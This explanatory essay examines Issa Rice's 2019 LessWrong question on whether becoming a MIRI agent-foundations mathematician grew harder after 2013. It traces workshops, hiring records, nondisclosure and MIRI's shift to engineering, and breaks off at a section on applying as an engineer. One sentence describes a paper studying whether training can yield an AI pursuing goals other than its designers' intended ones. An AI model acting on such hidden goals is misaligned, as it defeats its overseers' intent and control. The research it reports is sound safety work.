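# Issa Rice on whether it became harder to become a MIRI mathematician between 2013 and 2019

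## What Rice asked, and what a MIRI mathematician was

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. For some years it mainly did mathematics, and it paid a small staff to do this full time. On 29 October 2019 Issa Rice asked on the forum LessWrong whether it had become harder since 2013 for a newcomer to get one of those jobs. MIRI seemed to have stopped hiring mathematicians in mid-2017, and Rice wanted to know why.

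Rice is an independent researcher who keeps records of the AI safety field. In an undated forum comment, Rice described five years of contract work for various individuals and organisations. The results include a detailed chronology (Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*) and a database of who has worked where (riceissa's *AI Watch and Org Watch*). Rice later co-wrote a paper on the arguments for MIRI's research.

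The year 2013 is a sensible baseline because that is roughly when MIRI began to seriously need mathematicians. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. From 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit. It then sold the conference, took its present name in January 2013, and announced that April that it would do less public outreach and turn its research towards the mathematics of "Friendly AI", an older term for AI that is safe for people.

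### Agent foundations

In 2014 MIRI published its first research agenda, and the field of agent foundations took its name from the agenda's title. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an idealised agent should reason, make decisions and reason about itself. It is meant to reduce confusion about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

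A real AI system would be part of the world it acts on, whereas textbook models usually place the agent outside that world, like a player at a board game. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) says that, as a result, there is no clear boundary between the system and its surroundings, the system is smaller than the environment it has to understand, it must reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. MIRI calls this cluster of problems embedded agency.

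One of the problems is how an agent can trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Suppose an AI system acts only when it can prove, in some formal system of mathematics T, that the action is safe. It is about to build a more capable successor that will follow the same rule and use the same T. Before it switches the successor on, it has to prove that the successor's actions will be safe. It can read the successor's code and establish that the successor never acts without a proof of safety in T. It then needs the step from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", and Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, blocks that step. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and T ⊢ for "the following has a proof in T". The theorem is then:

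If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T proves the step for a given statement only if T already proves the statement itself. The first system would therefore have to prove in advance that each of its successor's actions is safe, and there is little point in building a successor if its predecessor must work out every move beforehand. A suitably strong formal system can avoid this problem by proving a weaker one reliable, but then each generation must reason in a weaker system than the one before, even though the machines are supposed to improve.

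Problems of this kind are called robust delegation. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, list it with embedded world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet settled) and subsystem alignment. "Highly reliable agent designs" is another name for much the same agenda. Rice and Manheim observe that the work borrows from philosophy, mathematics and computer science, but that none of these disciplines has embraced or fully evaluated it. This probably meant that no university degree showed someone was ready for the job, so MIRI had to find or train its own people and judge them itself.

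A candidate also had to believe that the work was worth doing, and its supporters gave different reasons. Rice and Manheim separate four:

- Incidental utility is the modest case, that the research yields some useful understanding, with no claim that it matters more than other safety work.
- Deconfusion is the claim that nobody can align advanced AI while still confused about what agency is, much as nobody could have flown to the Moon without calculus.
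- Precise specification goes further and promises a theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up.
- Prediction promises a theory that covers any AI system whatever, including those that engineers build by methods they do not understand.

All but the first imply that alignment will fail without this research. That is a strong thing to ask a new employee to accept.

### The post

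Rice first divided MIRI's research staff into "MIRI mathematicians", who had published a paper or a post in agent foundations, and "MIRI engineers", who had not. From the team page at the time, Rice counted seven mathematicians: Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Rice counted six engineers: Jesse Liptrap, Nick Tarleton, Buck Shlegeris, Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett. The labels were Rice's own, and as Rice understood it, MIRI called all of them researchers.

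"Mathematician" is a loose word here, since the work resembles theoretical computer science with a lot of logic more than what a mathematics department does. Rice also doubted whether the split between mathematicians and engineers was reasonable, because MIRI no longer made its recent work public. The doubt was fair, since Rice's rule sorts people by what they have published, and in 2018 MIRI had adopted a policy of keeping most results internal by default. A mathematician who joined that year and worked only on internal projects would have published no papers or posts, and so would have been classed as an engineer. One hint of this is that Shlegeris, an engineer on Rice's list, described the technical half of the job as thinking about various kinds of maths and implementing things related to it, in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session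 from November 2019.

Rice's central observation was that, as far as Rice could tell, MIRI had hired no new mathematicians since mid-2017. Rice based this on a self-made table of staff and on what appeared to be MIRI's last blog post announcing such hires, and explicitly assumed that there were no unannounced ones. Such records are limited to publicly available information. The instructions for riceissa's database direct contributors to archived team pages, LinkedIn, blog posts and Facebook. MIRI was certainly hiring people in these years. In announcing its December fundraiser, MIRI (2019) credited donors with helping it double its alignment research team over the previous two years.

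Rice then divided the possible causes into demand and supply. Demand might have fallen because MIRI needed fewer new people or had become more selective, and supply might have fallen because there were fewer or weaker candidates. Rice thought both had probably changed, but guessed that demand explained most of the gap, because the AI safety field had grown so much that MIRI must have had more people to choose from, yet it still was not picking any.

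That argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A larger field gives MIRI more candidates only if the newcomers suit MIRI and have not already gone elsewhere, and Rice's list of explanations includes reasons to doubt both.

Rice made the question concrete with a thought experiment about Nate Soares, a Google engineer with no experience of mathematical research who discovered LessWrong in 2013 and was a full-time researcher at MIRI by April 2014. Rice asked whether MIRI would have hired Soares if he had discovered LessWrong in 2019 instead, how long that would have taken, and where he would have ended up if not.

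Someone's discovery of LessWrong is a natural point to start measuring from. Yudkowsky launched the forum in 2009, and Timelines quotes MIRI's own account of that year, which called the forum "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI was the old Singularity Institute).

Rice made two adjustments to keep the comparison fair. First, the 2019 Soares is six years younger than the real one, so that he arrives at the same age. Second, Rice asked readers to imagine that something had magically kept this Soares from finding LessWrong sooner. The site had been around for a decade by 2019, and Rice assumed that the people best suited to it tended to find it early, so a latecomer would otherwise be a weaker candidate on average, even at the same age.

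The two adjustments hold the candidate's age and ability fixed while MIRI and its surroundings change, which removes the quality of applicants from the comparison. Other supply-side causes could still matter, since another organisation might have hired him first.

Rice chose Soares because he had blogged about his path in unusual detail, but conceded that Soares might be an outlier in his capacity for study and research. Someone who far exceeds a standard will also meet a somewhat higher one, so even a confident conclusion that Soares could have succeeded in 2019 would be little evidence that a merely good candidate could have.

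The post went on to list what might have changed between the two dates:

- Other AI safety organisations now competed for the same people, so that OpenAI, for instance, might have hired the later Soares.
- More people wanted to enter the field.
- MIRI had stood for the whole of AI safety in 2013 and for one particular view within it by 2019, so a recruit had to agree with more.
- MIRI had become less open, through its policy on disclosure and its thinner presence on public forums, which made its research harder to learn and its researchers harder to meet.
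- MIRI had started a second, software-based research programme, its "new research directions", and might have turned the later Soares into an engineer.
- The research workshops, where outsiders had worked on open problems alongside MIRI's staff, had dried up, and Rice had heard that a bigger team made them less necessary.
- New programmes had appeared, including a summer fellowship, internships, workshops under the name AI Risk for Computer Scientists and a scheme to retrain people for safety work, and the fellowship in particular seemed to do some of the workshops' recruiting.
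- The research team had grown, so that MIRI might have filled its basic positions, or each further researcher might have added less because the work was hard to divide.
- MIRI had far more money.

Rice pointed out that growth in interest and funding should have led to more hiring, so neither could explain the lack of it. Rice took no position on the other items. Rice described the list as brainstorming and said explicitly that it might be incomplete and that a given item might not be likely.

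### What "harder" could mean

Rice asks whether it was "harder" to become a MIRI mathematician, which could mean three things, any of which could be true without the others. First, there may have been fewer openings. If MIRI had filled its basic positions, or preferred to spend its money on engineers, a candidate as good as any it had hired could have found no job to apply for. Second, MIRI may have required more ability, expertise or agreement with its outlook from the people it hired. This can happen even while the number of jobs rises, if the number of applicants rises faster. Third, it may have become harder to prepare for the job. Without workshops, and with most new results kept internal, a newcomer might have needed more time to reach the same level, or might never have worked out what to study and whom to talk to.

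The distinction matters because the main evidence, two years without a new mathematician, fits all three explanations. MIRI could have had no vacancies, it could have had vacancies and turned everyone down, or good candidates could have dropped out along the way. Rice's questions about the later Soares help a little. Asking how long he would have taken addresses the path, but asking whether MIRI would have hired him at all doesn't separate openings from standards.

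### The replies

The post received 65 points, two answers and one comment. The first answer's writer hoped that someone from MIRI would join the thread and asked whether anyone there was thinking about how to bring in new talent, given what Rice had raised, but offered no explanation.

The second answer came from Stephen James, who had found LessWrong in 2018 and had a background fairly similar to Soares's. James had wondered about the same thing for a year and concluded, "in absence of more information", that MIRI was full in the way a person is after a meal, so more mathematicians would be nice to have but would not help for a while. He was explaining the difficulty by a lack of openings, whereas the only commenter leaned towards the standard required. The commenter thought that quite a few people could produce relevant work occasionally, but very few could do so often enough to justify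 a full-time post.

None of the three wrote on MIRI's behalf or claimed any inside knowledge, so both explanations are outsiders' guesses. Three weeks later, Shlegeris answered questions about MIRI on the Effective Altruism Forum. Shlegeris spent about half the working week on recruitment and outreach and did most of MIRI's technical interviews, but those interviews were for engineering roles. Shlegeris also warned that the answers were personal views, not MIRI's.

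## How a newcomer was hired in the workshop years

In 2013 MIRI had almost no research staff for a newcomer to join. According to its *2013 in Review*, it had five full-time employees at the end of that year, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

MIRI (2013) explained the turn from outreach to research in a strategy post that April. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and two far more prestigious university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, were taking up the same cause. It chose mathematics over other kinds of research partly because the work was easier to buy. Few people knew enough to do useful research on how AI might develop and what to do about it, and others struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis had not been written down clearly. By contrast, a mathematician with the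 right background could quickly grasp a well-stated problem and might work on it without thinking it important for the world. When MIRI posted a draft of one result on its blog, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

MIRI was in no hurry to hire. "We may hire new mathematical researchers, but we might not," it wrote. Money was one constraint, but the main reason was that MIRI did not yet know how to produce this kind of research efficiently. Small workshops, at about $5,000 each, were a cheaper way to learn than paying salaries. A trial workshop with four people in November 2012 had already produced a new result in probabilistic logic. MIRI therefore started with workshops, which it also used to look for people to hire.

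### The steps

Newcomers started with a reading list. Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, posted *Course recommendations for Friendliness* on LessWrong, and MIRI's website carried such a list from March 2013. Helm's list covers roughly a degree's worth of courses, from set theory, logic and computability to linear algebra, quantum computing and cognitive science. Helm considered Friendly AI mostly a maths problem, and a colleague added in the comments that MIRI was not then looking for great programmers. Helm asked readers who already knew most of the material to get in touch, because MIRI rarely heard from such people. The page on MIRI's website drew more visitors than the donations page, but only about a dozen people contacted MIRI about it in 2013.

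The newcomer then applied to attend a workshop. For the July 2013 workshop, MIRI invited anyone with "a strong mathematics background" to apply, and it promised to tell applicants about later workshops well before announcing them publicly.

MIRI received 227 applications through its form between June and the end of December, not counting spam and people who were clearly incapable of mathematical research. It had judged 60 of them promising and was still processing 47, so it had approved about a third of the roughly 180 it had finished processing. Of those 60, 23 attended a workshop in 2013 (38% of the promising applicants and 10% of all applicants). About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI.

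The workshops that MIRI held after it opened the form had between 8 and 13 participants, so places were scarce. Some of the other 37 promising people may have been waiting for a suitable date, so the 10% may understate how many applicants were good enough.

MIRI held five workshops in 2013. The April workshop lasted three weeks and the others a week each. They opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems, and then everyone worked on them together. In April the group tackled as many problems as it could, so that MIRI could learn which were tractable and which people were likely to contribute. Later workshops were narrower. For example, the July workshop dealt with self-reference, including the obstacle from Löb's theorem, and the September workshop dealt with decision theory. The workshops were very good job interviews for people without research credentials, because MIRI could watch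 them do the job for a week.

A participant who did well could become a research associate, an outside collaborator who kept another job. An associate could then become a research fellow, which was a permanent full-time post.

The five workshops had 35 participants in total, including Yudkowsky. Fifteen had a PhD, nine of them in mathematics, and only three were assistant professors or above. Nearly all were under 30 and had published little. MIRI clearly did not insist on credentials, but it wanted more experienced participants, who would know the related results, have better research habits and be able to write papers that passed peer review. If it had found them, someone like Soares would have faced more competition for a place.

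At the end of the year, MIRI expected to hire two of the participants, about 6% of the 34 outsiders and fewer than 1% of applicants. Even the second figure overstates how often the application form led to a hire, because one of the two, Benya Fallenstein, had attended the April workshop before the form existed. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, announced both hires in a short talk in March 2014 and told the audience to mark the date as the point when "MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team".

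### Soares's path

The other hire was Nate Soares, the Google engineer in Rice's thought experiment. He had degrees in computer science and economics, and had also taken two university mathematics courses, multivariable calculus and real analysis. Around the start of the year he read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on LessWrong, and by August he was donating to MIRI and studying.

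In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, Soares (2014) reported that he studied for slightly under 500 hours from 11 August to 12 December 2013 while working full time. He read seven textbooks and finished five. Two were about psychology and turned out to have little to do with MIRI's research. The rest covered category theory, set theory, model theory, computability and provability logic, the branch of logic that includes Löb's theorem. He also worked through several of MIRI's papers. MIRI credited its course list with making this possible and said he could not have attended a workshop that year without it.

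Soares studied in public, reviewing the textbooks as he finished them and summarising two of the papers. He later wrote that he had "successfully signaled my competence and my drive to the right people". MIRI then invited him to the first two days of its December workshop, with the option of staying longer if things went well. They did, and he helped Fallenstein with a new result on how a system can trust its successors.

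In early January 2014 MIRI invited him to become a research associate. At that point he meant to stay at Google. When a reader asked about this, he said that MIRI had limited money for full-time researchers, and that if it did start hiring, he should certainly not be at the top of the list. But on 13 March MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired him, and told anyone else who wanted to join the team to apply for a workshop.

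Sources differ on when Soares became a fellow. He later wrote that it was about a month after he was invited to be an associate, which suggests February, but Rice gives April. Muehlhauser said in March that both new researchers would be "joining us shortly", so Soares may have accepted in February and started in April. Either way, he went from opening the first textbook to a full-time job in about eight months.

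Rice worried that Soares might be an outlier. Soares himself thought that "there is no magic to it", and that anyone who studied the right material, did the exercises and wrote up what they had learned could pick up the necessary mathematics in a reasonable time. He added that he was only one person and that his methods might not work for others.

Rice's worry looks justified, though, because few newcomers in any year could have matched Soares's record. He had been two years ahead of his classmates in mathematics and had won regional competitions. He studied for 30 to 40 hours in most weeks, on top of a full-time job. Once at MIRI, he wrote a dozen papers in about a year, according to *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*, a June 2015 forum post marking his promotion.

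Soares was also lucky with his timing. The next workshop, in May 2014, was only for people who had attended one before, because MIRI wanted to see what a group could do without tutorials. MIRI's records show no other workshop until May 2015. If he had begun studying two months later, he might have missed the December workshop and waited more than a year for another chance.

### The other mathematicians

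Rice's list had six mathematicians besides Yudkowsky, who did not need to be recruited. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the participants of nearly every workshop from 2012 to 2018, so it can be used to check whether the others joined the same way as Soares. The table shows the six mathematicians' workshop attendance and the dates they joined. Most of the dates come from MIRI's announcements, chiefly MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) and MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), and the date for Soares comes from Rice.

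| Mathematician | First listed workshop | Listed workshops before joining | Joined the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2013 | 4 | March 2014 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | 1 | April 2014 |
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015 | 1 | December 2015 |
| Sam Eisenstat | May 2015 | 4 | April 2017 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | August 2016 | 2 | by July 2017 |
| Abram Demski | July 2013 | 3 | by July 2017 |

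All six attended at least one workshop before they joined. The workshop counts are minimums because MIRI lists only institutions for four events in 2016. MIRI also describes everyone at the August 2016 workshop as a veteran, so Benson-Tilsen must have attended an earlier event.

The table also supports Rice's caution about Soares, who was the quickest of the six. Fallenstein took eleven months from first workshop to staff, Eisenstat almost two years and Demski about four.

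Workshops seem to have been one part of a longer period of working together before MIRI hired someone. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said in a 2015 interview that people always went through a phase of lower commitment before being hired. Demski's earlier work on logical uncertainty was already one of the topics of the July 2013 workshop, so MIRI knew his research before it hired him. Garrabrant was finishing a PhD in mathematics at UCLA when MIRI noticed him at its 2015 summer fellows programme, a training course, and through his steady stream of new results on its research forum. Eisenstat had also produced several results with MIRI before it hired him.

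Still, outsiders who got as far as a workshop had a fair chance of eventually being hired. Of the 34 who attended one in 2013, seven had joined the full-time research staff by mid-2017: Fallenstein, Soares, Demski, Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Marcello Herreshoff. Seven is about one in five, and far more than the two hires MIRI expected at first. The rate partly reflects selection, since MIRI chose whom to invite and often invited people it already rated highly.

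### Written advice, and a pause in hiring

In 2014 MIRI began to turn this path into instructions that anyone could follow. In May MIRI (2014) launched MIRIx, which paid for people around the world to run their own workshops. A workshop could be just a few friends reading MIRI's papers over snacks. Later that year Soares replaced Helm's course list with a research guide. In it he suggested that perhaps the shortest way to be hired was to study the listed material, go to a nearby MIRIx workshop a few times, then attend one or two of MIRI's own workshops and show an ability to contribute. He had taken the same route himself, except for the local workshops.

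In a later version of *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares described two ways for a newcomer to get into MIRI. They could attend a workshop and get to know the staff, or solve an open problem alone and post the solution on the research forum. He warned that workshops had limited places and that there was often a long wait between them. People could use the forum in the meantime, and Garrabrant's case suggests that MIRI read their posts.

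Newcomers had clear instructions, but MIRI did not always have a vacancy. In April 2014 it was actively looking for a mathematical researcher and offering competitive pay (MIRI 2014). By the second half of 2015 it had nearly stopped looking. It had begun that summer's fundraiser with three research fellows, Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and LaVictoire, and then hired Taylor in August, Critch in September and, according to its newsletter, Garrabrant in December. A fourth recruit, the former Google engineer Mihály Bárász, put off joining until the following year. Bourgon told the interviewer that because the team had just doubled, MIRI would not be actively looking for researchers for the next six months. Bourgon added that people who wanted to work there should still say so but have a backup plan, because MIRI could hire only a few.

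The gap turned out to be much longer than six months. When MIRI announced that Eisenstat and Herreshoff would start in April 2017, it called them the beginning of its first wave of new research fellowships since 2015. In between, it had added only Ryan Carey, as an assistant research fellow, in mid-2016. MIRI therefore went about sixteen months without a new research fellow, while still publishing advice on how to become one. In October 2019, Rice noticed a later, longer gap of a little over two years. During the earlier gap, MIRI kept holding workshops on agent foundations, and Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Demski all attended at least one in 2016, the year before it hired them.

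## What had changed at MIRI by 2019

MIRI kept hiring after mid-2017. In December 2017 it announced that it wanted about ten new research staff within two years, "mostly software engineers" (MIRI, 2017). MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three so far and estimated that the total would most likely be six to eight. By December 2019 MIRI had nearly met its target, having gained eight, with a ninth due to start in February (MIRI, 2019).

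MIRI hired engineers more slowly than it had hoped. In November 2018 Buck Shlegeris predicted that it would hire about ten over the next year, and a year later he estimated that it had hired around five. But MIRI was clearly recruiting, and with some success, so the question is why almost none of its hires were mathematicians.

### The new staff

Between them, MIRI and Rice name ten people who had joined the research staff, or agreed to join, after the last mathematicians. Nine of the ten appear to be engineers by Rice's rule, which is based on publications in agent foundations.

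In December 2017, MIRI announced that it had hired Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton as engineers, although Liptrap had a PhD in mathematics and Tarleton had studied proposed goal systems for AI at MIRI's first summer fellows programme. Buck Shlegeris, Ben Weinstein-Raun and Edward Kmett followed in 2018 from software jobs in industry. Kmett was a prominent programmer in Haskell, a language that suits abstract, mathematical code. Rice also classed James Payor as an engineer.

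The other four do not appear on Rice's list. Jeremy Schlatter had been a software engineer at Google and OpenAI. Rafe Kennedy had worked at a data science start-up and as an independent researcher on existential risk. Seraphina Nix, who started in February, was finishing a mathematics degree. MIRI mentioned no agent foundations publications by any of these three.

The fourth, Evan Hubinger, is hard to classify. He wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) with Scott Garrabrant and three others. The paper examines whether training can produce an AI system that pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. MIRI had mentioned the paper, under an earlier title, when describing its agent foundations work in 2018, and Garrabrant and Demski drew on it in their account of subsystem alignment, one of the standard problems in the field.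 But the paper is about machine learning, and at MIRI Hubinger planned to work on the same problem within amplification, a training method that Paul Christiano of OpenAI had proposed.

Hubinger was probably a mathematician under a literal reading of Rice's rule. If so, MIRI went nearly two and a half years without adding a mathematician, until late 2019. This doesn't undermine Rice's observation, which was based on the team page in October, before Hubinger appeared there.

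Rice's assumption that there were no unannounced hires is less certain. MIRI said that Nix would bring the research team to 20. The thirteen people on Rice's list and the four named later total only 17, so MIRI may have had about three researchers it had not named, unless it was counting differently. Shlegeris also said in November 2019 that MIRI would soon announce "some of" its new engineers, which suggests that it might not announce them all. One of the unnamed people could have been a mathematician, though nothing in the record suggests that any of them was.

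### The new research directions

In November 2018 several MIRI staff wrote a long strategy post, which Nate Soares signed as executive director. MIRI's new research directions involved building software, much of it in Haskell, to test ideas about alignment quickly. One aim was to find new foundations for optimisation that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the trial-and-error adjustment used to train today's neural networks.

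Soares said that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could now speed up MIRI's research, whereas earlier MIRI had only known how to use a rather unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI had also relaxed its demand that new people share its research taste very closely, because it now understood the research area better. A candidate needed roughly the ability of a top Google programmer, but did not need "a halo of destiny", a PhD or any research experience. A Google engineer with a taste for logic, like Soares in 2013, fits that description well.

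By its own account, MIRI wanted fewer mathematicians, as we would expect if the new programme is the main reason they are missing. MIRI (2018) told would-be applicants that it was still hiring for agent foundations, "though at a much slower pace". Rice later asked Shlegeris the LessWrong question directly. Shlegeris was unsure but guessed that it had become somewhat harder to become a mathematician at MIRI, because MIRI was enthusiastic about the new directions, had moved some of its management capacity to them, and had relatively more room there for engineering skills than for pure mathematics.

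This is the most direct evidence there is, but Shlegeris mainly interviewed engineers. When someone asked what to study for agent foundations, he said he didn't know and deferred to Garrabrant.

The point about management capacity is plausible because the new directions came from ideas by Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, three of the seven mathematicians on Rice's list. Soares had spent a period working mainly on these directions. The three were among the people best able to judge and supervise a new mathematician, so their move to the new work probably made MIRI slower to take one on, even if it had the money and a desk.

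The new programme doesn't fully explain why MIRI had no new mathematician for two years. In 2017 MIRI said it was still very interested in productive pure researchers who could work independently, and a slower pace could still have brought in some.

MIRI may also have become more selective. It certainly did with engineers, despite relaxing its requirements on taste. Shlegeris, who began recruiting in late 2017, had since concluded that small differences in ability produced large differences in output. The work was abstract, and the programming techniques helped people who understood them and hindered people who didn't. With few managers, engineers also had to decide for themselves what to work on. MIRI now wanted longer trials before offering anyone a permanent job. Shlegeris said nothing similar about mathematicians, but they too needed to work independently, so some of the same reasoning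 may have applied to them.

### Nondisclosure

In the same strategy post, MIRI explained why it kept most results internal. It was in a hurry, and it thought that explaining half-formed ideas took time and helped few outsiders. It also worried that an insight into alignment might help someone build more powerful AI, and it could not easily tell in advance which insights would. Researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought for this reason, and they reported that they could think more freely once MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms.

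Soares also listed the drawbacks, starting with recruitment. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate researchers because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations and see which ones worked. He called the drawbacks substantial and promised to work hard to offset the one affecting recruitment.

Shlegeris quoted a colleague, Rob Bensinger, as saying that MIRI had announced the policy in April 2017, only a few months before the last mathematicians joined. That date fits the gap Rice described better than the date of the 2018 post does.

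Secrecy explains the pattern of hiring less well. The new programme was the most secretive, and it was the one that grew. Agent foundations stayed fairly open. Demski published many of his research thoughts in 2019, for example, and MIRI contributed to the AI Alignment Forum, a public site for technical safety research that opened in 2018. If secrecy were the main obstacle, MIRI should have had more trouble hiring engineers than mathematicians.

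MIRI could test a programmer with interviews and a trial, but it had chosen mathematicians by working with them, sometimes for years, so having fewer outside collaborations may have hurt its hiring of mathematicians more. Shlegeris worried very little about losing criticism from casual readers, but regretted that deeply engaged outsiders, such as Christiano, could contribute less. Nondisclosure probably did make it harder for a newcomer to reach the research frontier and be noticed, but it can't be the main reason MIRI hired programmers and not mathematicians.

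### The end of the workshops

The table counts the research workshops by year from MIRI's own list.

| Year | Workshops | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5 | Agent foundations, with newcomers and regular collaborators |
| 2014 | 1 | Agent foundations, for veterans only |
| 2015 | 6 | Introductions to agent foundations |
| 2016 | 9 or 10 | Four on general AI safety, three on machine learning, the rest on agent foundations |
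| 2017 | 3 | One for people new to MIRI, one on machine learning, one on Christiano's research |
| 2018 | 1 | For research interns |
| 2019 | 0 | None |

The 2016 figure leaves out a duplicate entry for April. The figure is uncertain because the seventh workshop in the numbered series on logic, probability and reflection was in 2014 and the ninth was in November 2016. The eighth was probably the August 2016 workshop for veterans, which would make the 2016 figure ten.

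Rice was right that the workshops had stopped. MIRI's last agent foundations workshop for newcomers seems to have been a weekend in March 2017, and MIRI hired its last mathematicians within a few months of it. The only people at that workshop who were on Rice's list of mathematicians in 2019 were Garrabrant and Eisenstat, whom MIRI already knew well.

But a lack of workshops in 2018 and 2019 can't fully explain a lack of hires in the same years, because people often took a long time to get from a first workshop to a job. Forty outsiders attended the six introductory workshops in 2015. If they had taken about four years, as Demski did, some would have joined in 2019. By then only three of the forty were on Rice's list: Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Demski, who had first come in 2013. Seven of the 34 outsiders from 2013 had joined the staff within a similar time.

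The workshops had therefore become a poorer source of staff before they stopped. One reason may be that the 2013 workshops lasted at least a week and the 2015 ones only three days, which gave MIRI less time to watch people work. Some of the 2013 participants had also worked with MIRI before and were better prospects from the start.

Rice had heard that MIRI needed workshops less because its team had grown. This may be true, but MIRI doubled its team in late 2015 and then held more workshops in 2016 than in any other year. Most of the 2016 workshops were on other subjects, so MIRI had started to move away from its old way of finding mathematicians before it cut the number of workshops.

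### The programmes that replaced them

MIRI still offered newcomers a summer fellows programme, run with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. MIRI reported 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and over 170 for 30 places in 2018. The share of applicants who could get a place fell from 40% to less than 18%, but the 2018 programme had more places and was more mathematical.

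MIRI also took six interns for ten weeks in the summer of 2018. They all attended the fellows programme and did their own research, much of it on how a system can trust its successors. Soares recommended both the fellowship and the internships to mathematically inclined people who wanted to work on agent foundations. In 2019 MIRI again described the fellowship as the programme for mathematicians.

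The remaining two programmes mostly served engineers. AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) was a series of 4.5-day workshops that MIRI ran with CFAR. Shlegeris handled admissions. MIRI reserved the workshops for people who were probably above its technical hiring bar, although it did not expect to hire them all. It held eight in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. Weinstein-Raun had attended an early workshop of this kind, and by December 2019 the people MIRI hired or gave job trials typically came from the series.

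The retraining programme was much smaller. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for the programme, which supported skilled people for three to six months while they prepared to work on AI alignment. By November 2019 three people had received grants, and two had finished. Both had reproduced the results of several papers on deep reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. One found a job in AI safety and the other in data science. This would have been little help to someone hoping to work on logic at MIRI.

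These figures count against any explanation based on a shortage of candidates. The number of applicants to the programme for mathematicians more than tripled in a year, and MIRI called the 2018 applicants extremely strong. The programme's 30 places also exceeded the 23 workshop places filled through MIRI's application form in 2013. Newcomers could therefore still spend time with MIRI's researchers, but in a training programme rather than at a meeting to work on the team's current problems.

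But MIRI hired few of them. Hubinger took part in the 2018 workshop for interns and is the only plausible mathematician whom MIRI hired by the end of 2019. Some of the others may not have had enough time. Someone who started in summer 2018 had only about a year and a half, and Eisenstat and Demski had both needed longer.

### Team size, money and competition

Rice suggested that MIRI might have filled its basic research positions. But if MIRI had wanted to keep a fixed number of mathematicians, it should have replaced the several who left. LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Herreshoff had all been full-time researchers, and none of them was on Rice's list in October 2019. MIRI reported higher turnover among its researchers in 2017. It is not known to have hired any mathematicians to replace them in the next two years, so it had probably decided that it needed fewer.

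Rice also suggested that each additional researcher might add less because the work was hard to divide. Soares's post supports this for agent foundations. He valued the new directions partly because their progress scaled better with the hours people put in, which implies that the older work scaled worse. MIRI had once planned to level off at 13 to 17 research staff. By the end of 2017 it expected to grow beyond that, and it wanted most of the new hires to be engineers.

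Rice was right to set funding aside, since money was not the obstacle. MIRI spent roughly $1.9 million in 2017 and around $6 million in 2019, and it offered to pay excellent researchers whatever salary they needed. Soares expected nondisclosure to put donors off, but MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reported $951,817 from 348 donors, nearly twice its main target. Better funding may even have made it harder for mathematicians, since Soares gave MIRI's improved finances as one reason it could pursue the new directions alongside the old one.

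Competition from other employers is harder to judge. In 2018 Soares recommended three other employers with teams dedicated to technical alignment: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley. Christiano, who had been at MIRI's first workshop in 2012, was at OpenAI by 2017. But Schlatter came to MIRI after working at OpenAI, and Shlegeris joined after a month's trial at OpenAI that did not lead to an offer.

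Shlegeris also gave reasons why good people turned away from alignment research after getting close to it. Among those Shlegeris would have liked to have at MIRI, the most common reason was choosing to work on another important problem. Others stayed in a comfortable job or a PhD, or did not find the arguments convincing enough. These reasons show that MIRI lost good candidates, but not how many were mathematicians or how many went to rival safety teams.

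Rice's last point was that recruits now had to accept MIRI's particular view of AI safety as well as the importance of the subject. Soares admitted that many people found MIRI's outlook weird, and that some accepted it only after months or years. By 2019 people could more easily work on AI safety elsewhere without ever accepting it. He also warned that anyone who was unexcited by MIRI's older mathematical work would probably dislike the new research too. MIRI still managed to hire engineers, who had to pass much the same filter.

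## How newcomers could still enter agent foundations

Two replies to Rice's post suggested ways to enter the field, although neither writer offered them as advice. Stephen James, who had concluded that MIRI was "full", decided to take a degree in mathematics so that he would not miss research opportunities later. The commenter who thought that few people could produce relevant work often enough for a full-time post implied that newcomers could show steady output.

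A degree was the safer choice because it would keep its value even if MIRI never hired another mathematician. But MIRI had never insisted on credentials, and it had noticed both Garrabrant and Soares partly through their online posts, so regularly posting work was probably the better way to be noticed. This was slow and unpaid, and after the workshops stopped it was harder to find anyone at MIRI who would read the work.

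### Applying as an engineer

A newcomer could also apply for one of the software jobs MIRI was trying to fill and hope to move into research later. Two people who tried to get in through engineering recruitment wrote about it afterwards.

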